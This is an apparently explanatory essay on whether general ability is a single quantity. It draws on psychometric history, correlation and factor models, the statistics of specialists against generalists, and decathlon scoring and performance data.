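# Specialists, generalists and the question of whether general ability is one quantity

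## What it would mean for ability to be one quantity

General intelligence means an ability that a person would bring to every mental task, as distinct from skill at any one of them. Psychologists have tried to measure it since 1904 and still disagree about whether it exists in more than a statistical sense. The disagreement now matters outside psychology, because forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often plot the capability of each new model on a single axis and extend the line. Human talent does not look so one-dimensional. The best chess player is not the best mathematician, and the fastest sprinter is not the best all-round athlete.

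A specialist is a person or system trained or built for one narrow task or field, and a generalist performs many different tasks. Specialists usually beat generalists at the specialist's own task. Some people argue from this that "general intelligence" names no single quantity. If ability were one quantity, they say, whoever had the most of it would win at everything, and nobody does. They conclude that it makes no sense to talk of scaling up general intelligence, or to forecast the year in which machines will have more of it than people. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), for example, rejects the idea of a single quantity.

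The argument works only if ability is *entirely* one quantity, and believers in general intelligence have rarely held that. Success at chess might depend half on something general and half on years of chess. The world champion would then be a clever person who had also spent years playing, and would beat plenty of cleverer people who had not. The important question is how much of the variation between people a single number accounts for, and psychologists can measure that.

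### Correlation and the positive manifold

The basic tool is the correlation coefficient, *r*. To calculate it for two tests taken by the same group of pupils, we first rescale each test so that the average pupil scores 0 and a pupil one standard deviation above average scores +1. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average. We then multiply each pupil's two rescaled scores together, and *r* is the average of these products over the group. It runs from −1, where one score falls exactly as the other rises, through 0, where neither helps to predict the other, to +1. At *r* = 0.5, pupils who score +1 on the first test average about +0.5 on the second. The first test then accounts for a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variance in the second. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the square of the standard deviation.

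The English psychologist Charles Spearman applied this tool to the study of intelligence. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he collected the class rankings of boys at a preparatory school, tested how finely they could tell two musical tones apart, and obtained a ranking of their musical talent. He found these correlations:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
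|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for a set of tests in which scores on every test correlate positively with scores on every other. Some of the correlations are surprising. For example, musical talent correlated more strongly with success in Classics than with an ear for pitch.

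Spearman knew about the exceptions, and mentioned in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". He saw no contradiction, since a correlation describes a tendency and can be used to predict how often people will depart from it. He noted in another footnote that grades at Columbia University showed smaller correlations and a less regular pattern. He attributed this to students specializing, choosing the subjects that served their main purpose and limiting their effort in the others. He thought the natural correlations could be found only among pupils who still competed in every subject on roughly equal terms.

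Spearman's sample had only thirty-three boys, and his main results used just the twenty-two who took music lessons. The pattern has nonetheless held up well. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, lower than Spearman's figures but still substantial.

### Boiling many scores down to one

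A general factor, often written *g*, is a single number per person (or per AI model) that summarises what scores on many tests have in common. It is commonly computed as the first principal component. Each person can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis for each test. If the tests correlate, the cloud of points stretches out in one direction, and the first principal component is a person's position along that direction. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, describes principal components as the directions of greatest variance and stresses that finding them is pure algebra.

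As a formula, with *z* for a rescaled score and *w* for a weight:

G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

The weights are those that make the variance of G as large as possible, on the condition that their squares add up to 1. To find them, write the correlations as a square table R, with 1s on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself, and look for the set of weights that R merely stretches:

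R w = λ w

Several sets of weights satisfy this equation. The set with the largest λ (the largest eigenvalue) gives the first principal component. Each of the *k* rescaled tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is *k*, and G accounts for λ/*k* of it.

Spearman's first three subjects make a small example. The correlations are 0.83 between Classics and French, 0.78 between Classics and English, and 0.67 between French and English. The weights come out at

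G = 0.60 × Classics + 0.57 × French + 0.56 × English

For the Classics row, 1 × 0.60 + 0.83 × 0.57 + 0.78 × 0.56 is about 1.51, which is 2.52 times the Classics weight of 0.60. The other two rows give nearly the same multiple. So λ is about 2.52, and one number accounts for 2.52/3, or 84 per cent, of the variance in the three subjects.

Two imaginary pupils both have a G of 0.77. One scores +1.0 in Classics, +0.5 in French and −0.2 in English, while the other scores −0.3, −0.3 and +2.0 in the same subjects. The first is clearly better at Classics and French and the second is far better at English, but the general factor doesn't capture either difference.

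The 84 per cent overstates the strength of the general factor because it comes from only three tests. Even if the three were uncorrelated, the best single number would still capture a third of the variance. For a set of *k* tests that all correlate at the same *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so twelve tests at *r* = 0.45 give about 50 per cent. Published figures for people are similar. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the usual range as 40 to 60 per cent, and Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50. The general factor also depends little on who chose the tests, according to research Krakauer cites, in which general factors from independently built test batteries correlated with one another above 0.95.

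A single number accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores on mental tests. That is a large share for one number, but it still leaves plenty of room for specialists.

### What might lie behind it

Spearman's own explanation was a common cause. Suppose that each test score depends on one shared ability plus something peculiar to that test. Call a test's correlation with the shared ability its loading, *g*. Then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

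r(i, j) = g(i) × g(j)

For the three school subjects, this gives loadings of 0.98 for Classics, 0.84 for French and 0.79 for English. Multiplying them in pairs reproduces the three correlations exactly, but this is not evidence for a common cause, because three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution.

With more tests, the idea of one common cause can be checked. If it is right, dividing Classics' correlation with a third subject by English's correlation with that subject should give the same ratio whichever third subject is used. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music, which is close to constant for so small a school. Spearman called this regularity a hierarchy and concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The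 words in brackets leave open the possibility that the common cause is several functions rather than one.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the hierarchy does not require a common cause. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, replaced mental tests with dice. A "score" is the total of a set of dice, and two scores correlate if some of the same dice count towards both. In one pair of tests, Thomson throws twenty dice for the first score, leaves five of them lying on the table, and throws sixteen fresh ones to make up the second. The correlation is the number of shared dice divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

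r = 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.24

Thomson then designed ten tests out of 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards only one test. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five, so nothing in the set-up resembled a general factor. He and his students threw all 145 dice thirty-six times, to imitate a class of thirty-six boys, and applied Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 when there is a general factor. It averaged 1.04. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to begin distinguishing this arrangement from a true general factor. He also warned readers not to conclude that general ability is "a fiction", because the mathematics left the question open.

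Thomson later developed the dice example into a theory of the mind, in which every test draws a sample from a large stock of elementary "bonds". Suppose there are 100 bonds, and one test draws 60 at random and another draws 40. They will share about 24, so the dice formula gives a correlation of 24/√(60 × 40), or 0.49, which happens to be about the human average. This equals √0.60 × √0.40, so the square root of the fraction of bonds that a test uses plays the same role as Spearman's loading.

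Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that this match shows Thomson assumed what he set out to explain away, because if every bond can help with any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability. This is a fair complaint about the later theory, but it has less force against the dice of 1916, none of which counted towards more than half of the tests. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck criticised the theory on empirical grounds. They pointed out that some very narrow tests have high loadings, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, where a theory of widely shared bonds would predict a general loss.

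A third explanation needs neither a common cause nor shared parts. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, start from lakes. Suppose that an ecologist measures water quality, plant life and fish stocks in many lakes and finds that all of them correlate. Few ecologists would go looking for a single lake-quality substance, since the parts of an ecosystem sustain one another. Abilities might do the same as a child grows: better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The name for this is mutualism. Each ability *x* grows towards a ceiling *K* of its own, and the other abilities help it along:

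dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here *a* sets the speed of growth, and Mᵢⱼ is the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own ceiling plus the help it receives. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each, drew all the ceilings independently, and set every M to 0.05. With those numbers the end point works out as

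xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all sixteen ceilings) / 1.05

Every ability contains the same sum, so all of them correlate, at about 0.5. One person may have a high total because of exceptional ceilings for memory, another because of language, and a third because none of their ceilings is low. If *g* is a total like this, there is little reason to look for a single gene or brain region behind it.

The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a fourth explanation, process overlap theory, in 2016. It builds on Thomson's theory but replaces his unspecified bonds with named psychological processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) explains that a typical test item draws on some specific processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some processes of executive attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions.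 Many different tests draw on executive attention, but no single process is used in every item.

Under the theory, a strength can make up for a weakness only within the same domain. The chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of getting through each domain. Someone with a 0.9 chance on the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.3 chance on the attention part will solve it 27 per cent of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise that only to 30 per cent. Weak attention therefore lowers scores on very different tests, which makes the scores correlate. The theory also explains why verbal tests cluster with verbal tests and spatial tests with spatial tests, which Thomson's theory did not. Conway and colleagues admit that its weak point is that nobody has yet identified the attention processes.

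### Why the correlations cannot decide

Van der Maas and colleagues ran their simulation a second way, with no mutual help and with ceilings that correlated at 0.5, to stand in for a common cause. The correlations between abilities again came out near 0.5, and a single general factor again fitted the data well. A psychologist who saw only the two tables of test scores could not have told which population had a common cause. In this case the two models are mathematically equivalent, meaning they imply the same correlations with the same number of adjustable quantities. The models are not always equivalent. If abilities help one another in a ring, for example, no factor model gives the same result.

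Similarly, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call Thomson's bonds model and Spearman's model "statistically indistinguishable", although the two give radically different accounts of how the brain works. Shalizi, in the notebook entry *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), writes that Thomson's model can match the correlations of any factor model as closely as one likes, and wonders whether some other feature of the scores might distinguish the two.

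Computing a general factor also does not help establish whether ability is one quantity. Any table of wholly positive correlations yields a first principal component with a positive weight on every test, whatever produced the correlations. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that explains the regularity. Spearman believed in both, while the three rival theories accept psychometric *g* without assuming psychological *g*.

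The most direct way to distinguish these explanations would be to train one ability and measure the effect on the others. Improvement on one task that comes from training on another is called transfer, and each explanation predicts a different pattern of it. Under mutualism, a lasting gain in one ability should gradually improve the others. On Thomson's account, a gain should spread only to tests that share the trained bonds. If there is a single common cause, practice on one test should do little for the rest unless it somehow raises the cause itself.

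Test results from the first three years of life hardly predict results at eighteen. Mutualism explains this well, since abilities in that model start out unrelated and become correlated as they grow, though a defender of *g* could reply that tests for infants measure something else. Researchers have also proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and several other causes of *g*, but none has won general acceptance as its one source. This is some evidence against a single cause, but it would be stronger if proponents of the rival theories had done better at identifying the bonds and interactions they propose.

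### Three claims that go under one name

People who call intelligence a single quantity may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that scores on different tests are positively correlated, a pattern called the positive manifold. This is a statistical finding, and for human mental tests it is about as secure as anything in psychology. Ilić and Gignac report the same pattern among language models.

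A stronger claim is that one thing causes the scores to correlate. Whether this explanation is right for people remains open. Specialists' victories do little to settle it, because all four explanations allow for them. Spearman allowed each test its own specific factor, and most of Thomson's dice counted towards only one test each. Mutualism gives each ability its own limit, and process overlap theory includes separate verbal and spatial processes. A chess champion who is mediocre at algebra is a problem only for the view that nothing except general ability matters.

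The most ambitious claim is that general ability is one quantity that can keep rising without any obvious limit, and that forecasters can predict its course. Studies of human *g* offer little support for this, since they describe how people differ within the existing range. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, compares *g* to a "Fly-Q" that summarises which pigeons fly better than others. The Fly-Q would be of little use to someone trying to build the first aeroplane, who should ask how birds stay up at all. Similarly, *g* does not describe what separates humans from chimpanzees.

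Steady progress does not need a common cause, however. Economists forecast consumer prices with a single index without supposing that all goods contain one substance that makes them more expensive. A commenter on the forum post *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* makes a similar argument about AI. The commenter usually describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, as if intelligence were one number, but thinks the case for it is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of separate capacities. A generalist might even be a bundle of specialists. The essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* asks what would follow if generalists were hopelessly worse than specialists, and one of its answers is that engineers could network specialists together.

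A common cause would give forecasters a reason to expect the parts of ability to keep moving together. If one thing drives all the scores, progress on the tests researchers happen to run is evidence about tasks nobody has tested. If ability is instead a bundle of capacities, a forecaster needs another reason, perhaps the computing power and training data that all the capacities share, and has to keep checking that it still holds.

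## Why the best performer on one test is rarely the best overall

Pupils' scores at a school can show a strong general factor even when three different pupils win the prizes for mathematics, French and music. Arithmetic alone makes different winners likely. Specialists also win because practice time is limited, because some tasks demand opposite qualities, and because a designer can fit a system to the quirks of one task. Most of these causes are compatible with a general factor, but conflicting demands could in principle eliminate it.

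### Correlated scores at the extremes

Suppose that scores on tests A and B follow the bell curve and correlate at *r*. Among people who score *a* standard deviations above average on A, the average score on B is

expected B = r × a

and individual scores on B spread around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

About 1 person in 740 scores at least 3 standard deviations above average on test A. If the correlation *r* between tests A and B is 0.24, roughly the correlation between chess skill and intelligence, someone who scores +3 on A has an expected score on B of 0.24 × 3 = 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.97. A score of 0.72 is higher than about three-quarters of the population's, but the chance of reaching +3 on B as well is only about 1 in 100. If *r* is 0.8, the expected score rises to 2.4 and the standard deviation falls to 0.6, but the person still falls short of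 +3 on B about five times in six.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) simulates how often the top scorer on test A is also the top scorer on test B. At *r* = 0.25, this happens 18 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 11 per cent in a group of twenty, compared with 10 and 5 per cent by chance. The correlation must be about 0.78 in a group of ten, and 0.91 in a group of a hundred, for the top scorer on A to have an even chance of also being top on B. *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) proved that the two maxima become independent as the group grows, so any correlation short of perfect eventually becomes too weak to give an even chance.

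If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, about the human average, each correlates at 0.71 with the total of all ten. Someone who scores 3 standard deviations above average on one test therefore has an expected total about 2.1 standard deviations above average. With these correlations, in any group of seven or more people, the top scorer on a given test will probably not have the highest total.

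*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) points out that players in the NBA, the top American basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches, but thousands of taller American men don't play in it. One possible explanation is that too much of a helpful trait does harm, so that very tall players lose agility. Lewis guesses that such hidden drawbacks are common, but doubts that they can explain a pattern that appears almost everywhere.

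In the toy model in *Why the tails come apart*, wealth is the sum of two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every ten people at +4 standard deviations in intelligence, there are several hundred at +3. The most conscientious of the ten will be at about +1.5, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the several hundred will be at about +3, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, even though more intelligence always adds to wealth.

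Gwern warns against arguing that A doesn't matter to B just because the best person at A is not the best at B. This can happen at any correlation below 1, even 0.9999 if the group is large enough. It is not evidence against a general factor, because a general factor that accounts for half the variance would routinely produce it.

### A limited budget of practice

Champions have usually practised their own event far more than anyone else has. A toy model, made up here for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows how much this could matter. Skill at a task is the square root of effective hours of practice, so that doubling someone's skill takes four times the hours. Effective hours are the hours spent on the task itself plus a fraction *t* of the hours spent on other tasks:

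skill = √(own hours + t × other hours)

If a score on a task is the square root of effective practice hours, a specialist who spends 10,000 hours on one task scores 100 on it. A generalist who spreads the same 10,000 hours evenly over ten tasks practices each for 1,000 hours. If practice on one task doesn't help with the others, the generalist scores about 32 on every task. If half of the practice on each task carries over to the others, the generalist has 1,000 + 0.5 × 9,000 = 5,500 effective hours on every task and scores about 74.

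The generalist can draw level by practising more. With a budget of H hours, effective hours on each task are H × (0.1 + 0.9t), and the generalist needs these to reach 10,000:

| Fraction that carries over (*t*) | Generalist's score on each task | Budget needed to match the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 10 times as large |
| 0.1 | 44 | 5.3 times |
| 0.25 | 57 | 3.1 times |
| 0.5 | 74 | 1.8 times |
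| 0.9 | 95 | 1.1 times |

The square root affects the scores but not the break-even budgets in the last column, which would be the same for any curve on which more practice means more skill. The outcome depends on how much practice transfers and how much larger a budget the generalist can get. Transfer also helps the specialist. At *t* = 0.5, a specialist who has never tried the other nine tasks scores 71 on each, only three points behind the generalist.

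The curve does affect how much a generalist loses by dividing a fixed budget. In the toy model, halving the hours still leaves 71 per cent of the skill, even with no transfer. Biologists sometimes assume a larger loss. In the microbial model of *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities*, a generalist that divides its resources equally between two enzymes grows half as fast on each food as a specialist would. The model also has a parameter called the "cost of generalism", an exponent on each enzyme's share, and setting it to 2 would cut the generalist's growth rate to a quarter of the specialist's.

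Whether limited budgets count against a general factor depends on how much the budgets differ. Suppose four people divide their weekly practice between chess and the piano. Two have 20 hours each. One spends 12 on chess and 8 on the piano, and the other does the reverse. The other two have 10 hours each and split them 6 to 4 and 4 to 6. Between people with equal budgets, an extra hour of chess means an hour less of piano, a correlation of −1. Across all four, however, chess and piano hours correlate at +0.43, because two of the people have more time for both.

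Biologists call this the Y model, after a stream of resources that forks in two. As *A shared mechanism of defense against predators and parasites* explains, the model predicts a visible trade-off between two traits only when individuals differ more in how they divide their resources than in how much they have. In *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, yeast cell size correlated positively with the size of the population the cells could sustain across all three growth media together, which contained different amounts of sugar, but negatively within each medium (−0.65, −0.96 and −0.87). *Effects of variation in resource acquisition during different stages* similarly found that among burying beetles, which raise their young on a carcass, mothers with more offspring had significantly smaller ones only when the carcass was small.

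*How much energetic trade‐offs limit selection?* criticizes the model for assuming that how an animal divides its resources doesn't depend on how much it has, which is often false. The assumption is probably false for people too, since someone with plenty of free time may take up more hobbies. Still, if some people have more time, better teaching or quicker learning than others, scores on different tests can correlate positively even though an hour spent practicing one skill can't be spent on another. Spearman's remark about Columbia students is consistent with this, because students who choose where to put their effort differ more in how they divide it.

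### When one task's gain is another's loss

More practice is no remedy if the quality that helps with one task does harm in another. Extra body weight, for example, helps a shot-putter and slows a distance runner. Suppose that general fitness accounts for 50 per cent of the variance in both events, weight accounts for 30 per cent but works in opposite directions, and fitness and weight are unrelated. An athlete one standard deviation heavier than average then gains about 0.55 standard deviations in the shot-put and loses as much in the race. The correlation between the events is

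r = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

so fitter athletes still tend to be better at both. If instead fitness accounted for 30 per cent and weight for 60, the correlation would be −0.30. Trade-offs can therefore weaken a general factor, and if they are strong and widespread enough they can abolish it.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a similar hypothetical case for AI. Minds have three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and a mind's power is the product of the three. If minds with abilities of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) were equally hard to build, their powers would be 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so a builder should choose the extreme specialist. The essay suggests that this could happen if raising a social mind's spatial ability upset a delicate balance in it. But the conclusion depends entirely on the assumed difficulty of building each mind. If a (14, 14, 14)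 mind were as easy to build, its power would be 2,744, and the all-rounder would be the better choice.

The existence of specialists does not prove that trade-offs exist. *Field-based insights to the evolution of specialization* compared two related plants, one that lives in a wide range of habitats and one confined to a few. Neither species showed the expected trade-off, and genetic lines that did well in one combination of light and crowding also tended to do well in others. According to the paper, however, a small genetic sample can miss a trade-off. Muscle types and limb proportions also ought to force trade-offs in athletics, but positive correlations between different athletic performances are common among vertebrates, as Walker and Caddigan note in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*.

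### Designs that exploit one task

A designer can also build knowledge of a task into the system that performs it. A program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names can look at the name in the middle, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and repeat. This takes about 20 steps, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one name. A program that assumes nothing about the order has to check names one at a time, which takes about 500,000 steps on average. If the list is shuffled, the fast program will nearly always miss the name, while the slow one will work as well as before.

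The fast program is 25,000 times as efficient, but nobody would call it more intelligent. It is more efficient because the programmer supplied a fact about alphabetical lists. Such a result is poor evidence for or against general ability. It shows that a system can excel at one task without general ability, but not that other systems lack general ability or that it would be useless on other tasks.

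*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* mentions the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no program can perform well in every possible environment. The essay treats them as uninteresting as they stand, since a useful generalist needs to do well only in most of the environments that matter. It raises the possibility that a stronger theorem might make generalists hopeless even there, but doesn't offer one. A commenter objects that people specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution produced no specialists. These human specialists are general learners who have spent years on one field. A generalist that can program could also write the fast search itself whenever it met an alphabetical list.

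### How studying champions hides a general factor

Anyone who looks only at champions is likely to underestimate how strongly abilities are correlated. One reason is range restriction, the shrinking of a correlation when a study includes only people within a narrow band of ability. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, mention that among professional basketball players, height has a trivial and sometimes negative correlation with performance. Very few short people reach that level, so the remaining differences in height can explain little.

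The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If *u* is the standard deviation of A in the selected group divided by its standard deviation in the whole population, a correlation of *r* becomes

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In the top 1 per cent on A, *u* is about 0.31, so a correlation of 0.5 in the population falls to 0.18. An extra point on A still goes with an average of half a point more on B. The correlation is lower because A varies much less in this group, while everything else that affects B varies as much as before.

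Kell and Wai argue that this has misled people into thinking that ability stops mattering above some threshold. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell, for example, wrote that IQ points beyond about 120 bring no measurable advantage. Kell and Wai reply with data from a long-running American study of children who scored very highly on a university admissions test at 12 or 13. Of those in the top 1 per cent, 24 per cent later earned a doctorate, compared with 31 per cent of a group in the top 0.5 per cent and 44 per cent of a group in the top 0.01 per cent. The proportions holding patents were 5, 13 and 15 per cent. The proportions with a peer-reviewed publication rose less regularly, at 21, 32 and 24 per cent, but overall the results give little support to a threshold.

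The choice of sample can also distort other findings about expertise. In *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014) compared two databases of about 120,000 chess players each. The international federation's database contained mostly strong players, while the German federation's included beginners. Players in the international database seemed to start at a high level and improve slowly, but those in the German one improved much faster. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić suggest that such differences help explain why researchers disagree about the age at which players peak.

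A selection effect, a correlation that the choice of sample creates or reverses, can be even more misleading. Suppose seven applicants to a college have these marks in mathematics and English: (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 4), (3, 6), (6, 3) and (5, 5). Across all seven, the marks correlate at +0.44. The college admits the last three, whose totals are at least 9, and among them the correlation is −0.93. Because the college turned away everyone who was weak at both subjects, a lecturer who met only the admitted students would wrongly conclude that mathematical talent comes at the expense of English. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* reports that mathematical and verbal scores on the SAT, the American admissions test, also correlate positively overall but negatively within any one school.

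For two equally weighted scores that follow the bell curve, selecting on the total changes the correlation to

r′ = [v(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [v(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

where *v* is the fraction of the total's variance that survives the selection. For the top 1 per cent, *v* is about 0.097, and a correlation of +0.5 becomes −0.55. Beren (2021) reached a similar result by simulation, turning strong positive correlations into strong negative ones at ordinary parameter values. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* combines simulations with records from chess and athletics and finds that samples of elite performers can produce misleading trade-offs. Critics have raised this objection against Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review of how world-class performers develop.

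### What would refute a general factor

A fair test would choose specialists only for success in their own field, then compare them with the general population at tasks they have never practised. Comparing them with the champions of those tasks would prove nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.24, specialists at +3 in their own field should average +0.72 elsewhere. The average of 25 such people would have a standard error of about 0.19, so a sample of that size would be enough to distinguish 0.72 from zero. If specialists from many fields were average or worse outside them, that would be strong evidence against a general factor.

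The equivalent result in a table of correlations would be an average close to zero across a wide range of tasks in an unselected sample. That too would leave nothing for a common cause to explain. The average could not be strongly negative, because its minimum for *k* tasks is −1/(*k* − 1). For ten tasks the minimum is −0.11, which would occur if everyone had the same total ability and differed only in how it was divided among the tasks.

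## Decathletes and single-event athletes

The decathlon provides a ready-made table of correlations of this kind, because the same people compete in ten different events. The first day consists of the 100 metres, long jump, shot put, high jump and 400 metres, and the second of the 110-metre hurdles, discus, pole vault, javelin and 1,500 metres. Specialists compete in each event separately, so it is also easy to see how far the best decathletes are behind them.

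### How the points work

A decathlete's total is the sum of ten scores. In the tables of the IAAF (2001), the world governing body that has since renamed itself World Athletics, the formulas are

races: points = a × (b − time)ᶜ

jumps and throws: points = a × (distance − b)ᶜ

Each event has its own a, b and c. The constant b is the mark that earns zero points. The exponent c is above 1 in every event, from 1.05 in the shot put to 1.92 in the hurdles, so each further improvement of the same size earns more than the last. For the 100 metres, a is 25.4347, b is 18 seconds and c is 1.81. A time of 10.40 seconds therefore earns 25.4347 × 7.60¹·⁸¹ = 999.3 points, which officials round down to 999. Running a tenth of a second faster adds about 22 points at 11 seconds and 25 points at 10.

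Points are not a ratio scale, so twice the points does not mean twice the ability. Someone who takes 18 seconds to run 100 metres scores zero but can still run. A time of 12.8 seconds earns about half as many points as one of 10.4, although the faster runner is only about 23% faster.

Points are also hard to compare between events. Crawford and Salmistu (2026), in *Fair Decathlon Model Discussion*, ask whether a high jump of 2.00 metres is as good as a 1,500 metres in 4 minutes 30 seconds. The tables award 803 points for the first and 745 for the second, but it isn't clear what would make that right or wrong. Until 1984 officials also wanted the tables to compare specialists in different events, so world records had to score about the same. They then dropped that aim, relied mainly on decathletes' results, and tried to ensure that nobody could win through one outstanding event. Many German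 coaches still thought the throws and the 1,500 metres were underrated, according to *International scoring tables overdue* (2004). NRICH's *Decathlon* points out that people chose the tables, and that different tables might have produced different Olympic medallists.

### Three totals

An athlete who equalled the world records in all ten decathlon events, as they stood in the summer of 2026, would score 12,687 points. The best marks achieved in each event within a decathlon add up to 10,685. The highest total by one person is 9,126, which the French decathlete Kevin Mayer scored in 2018.

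| Event | World record | Best in any decathlon | Mayer, 2018 | World record minus decathlon best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 m hurdles | 1,142 | 1,059 | 1,007 | 83 |
| 400 m | 1,164 | 1,060 | 889 | 104 |
| Long jump | 1,312 | 1,194 | 1,010 | 118 |
| 100 m | 1,202 | 1,066 | 963 | 136 |
| High jump | 1,244 | 1,071 | 850 | 173 |
| Pole vault | 1,335 | 1,152 | 1,051 | 183 |
| 1,500 m | 1,218 | 963 | 705 | 255 |
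| Shot put | 1,323 | 1,048 | 851 | 275 |
| Javelin | 1,331 | 1,040 | 918 | 291 |
| Discus | 1,416 | 1,032 | 882 | 384 |
| Total | 12,687 | 10,685 | 9,126 | 2,002 |

Mayer's total is 3,561 points below the total for the ten world records. Of this, 2,002 points separate the world records from the decathlon bests. The other 1,559 arise because no decathlete is best at everything. Nine different athletes hold the ten decathlon bests, and Mayer holds none of them. The middle column overstates how good all-rounders are at individual events, because some of the nine are really specialists. Derek Drouin, for example, was the reigning Olympic high jump champion when he cleared 2.28 metres in a decathlon in 2017.

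Specialists lead decathletes by much more in some events than in others. The best hurdles time in a decathlon, 13.36 seconds, is about 5 per cent slower than the world record of 12.75, while the best discus throw, 57.70 metres, is 24 per cent shorter than the record of 75.56. Decathletes come closest in the sprints, hurdles and long jump, and are furthest behind in the throws and the 1,500 metres. One likely reason is that more of the ten events suit sprinters. *Grouping of decathlon disciplines* analysed the top 173 decathletes of 1986 to 2005 and found three clusters: the sprints, hurdles and jumps (six events), the throws (three), and the 1,500 metres. A decathlete gains more from a sprinter's build and training, which help in six events, than from stamina, which helps mainly in the 1,500 metres.

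Decathletes also have fewer chances to produce a good mark. They get three attempts in the long jump and each throw, while finalists in the separate events normally get six. They compete tired as well, sometimes with only half an hour between events, though tiredness may matter less than expected. The review *Performance and Health in Combined Events* describes an experiment that measured leg power with squat jumps and cycling sprints before and after each day of a decathlon, and found no decline. This result does not rule out tired arms or poor concentration.

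Tactics also affect decathletes' marks. A commenter on the article by Crawford and Salmistu calculates that Mayer needed only about 4:49 in the 1,500 metres to break the decathlon world record. He ran 4:36, slower than his personal best of 4:18. The rest of the specialists' lead presumably comes from body build and years of training for one event.

Top decathletes need not be outstanding in most events, even compared with other decathletes. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, estimated each athlete's underlying skill in each event and ranked it against that of other decathletes. Mayer was between the 62nd and 94th percentiles in all ten. Ashton Eaton, the previous record holder with 9,045 points, was at or near the top in the 100 metres, 400 metres and long jump, but only at the 40th percentile in the shot put and the 44th in the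 javelin. In their simulations, an athlete at the 95th percentile in every event had an average career best of 9,561 points. One at the 80th percentile in every event averaged 8,671, which is excellent but well short of the record.

### Do the ten events go together?

In 2002 the biologist Raoul Van Damme and colleagues looked for trade-offs in the best decathlon performances of 600 world-class athletes. Speed depends on muscle fibres that tire quickly, and endurance on slower fibres that don't, so they expected good sprinters to be worse at 1,500 metres. Instead, they found that every pair of events was positively correlated, meaning that athletes who were better at one event tended to be better at all the others.

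Van Damme and colleagues suspected that differences in overall quality were hiding the trade-offs. When they looked only at the 133 athletes with more than 8,000 points, the correlation between speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres was −0.21. They also adjusted for overall quality in the full group. Before comparing any two events, they arranged the athletes by their average in the other eight, co-author Robbie Wilson explained in HealthDay's *The Ten-Sport Trade-Off*. After this adjustment, thirteen of the 45 pairs of events were still positively correlated and thirty were not significantly correlated. In the remaining two pairs, the 100 metres and the shot put were each negatively correlated with the 1,500 metres.

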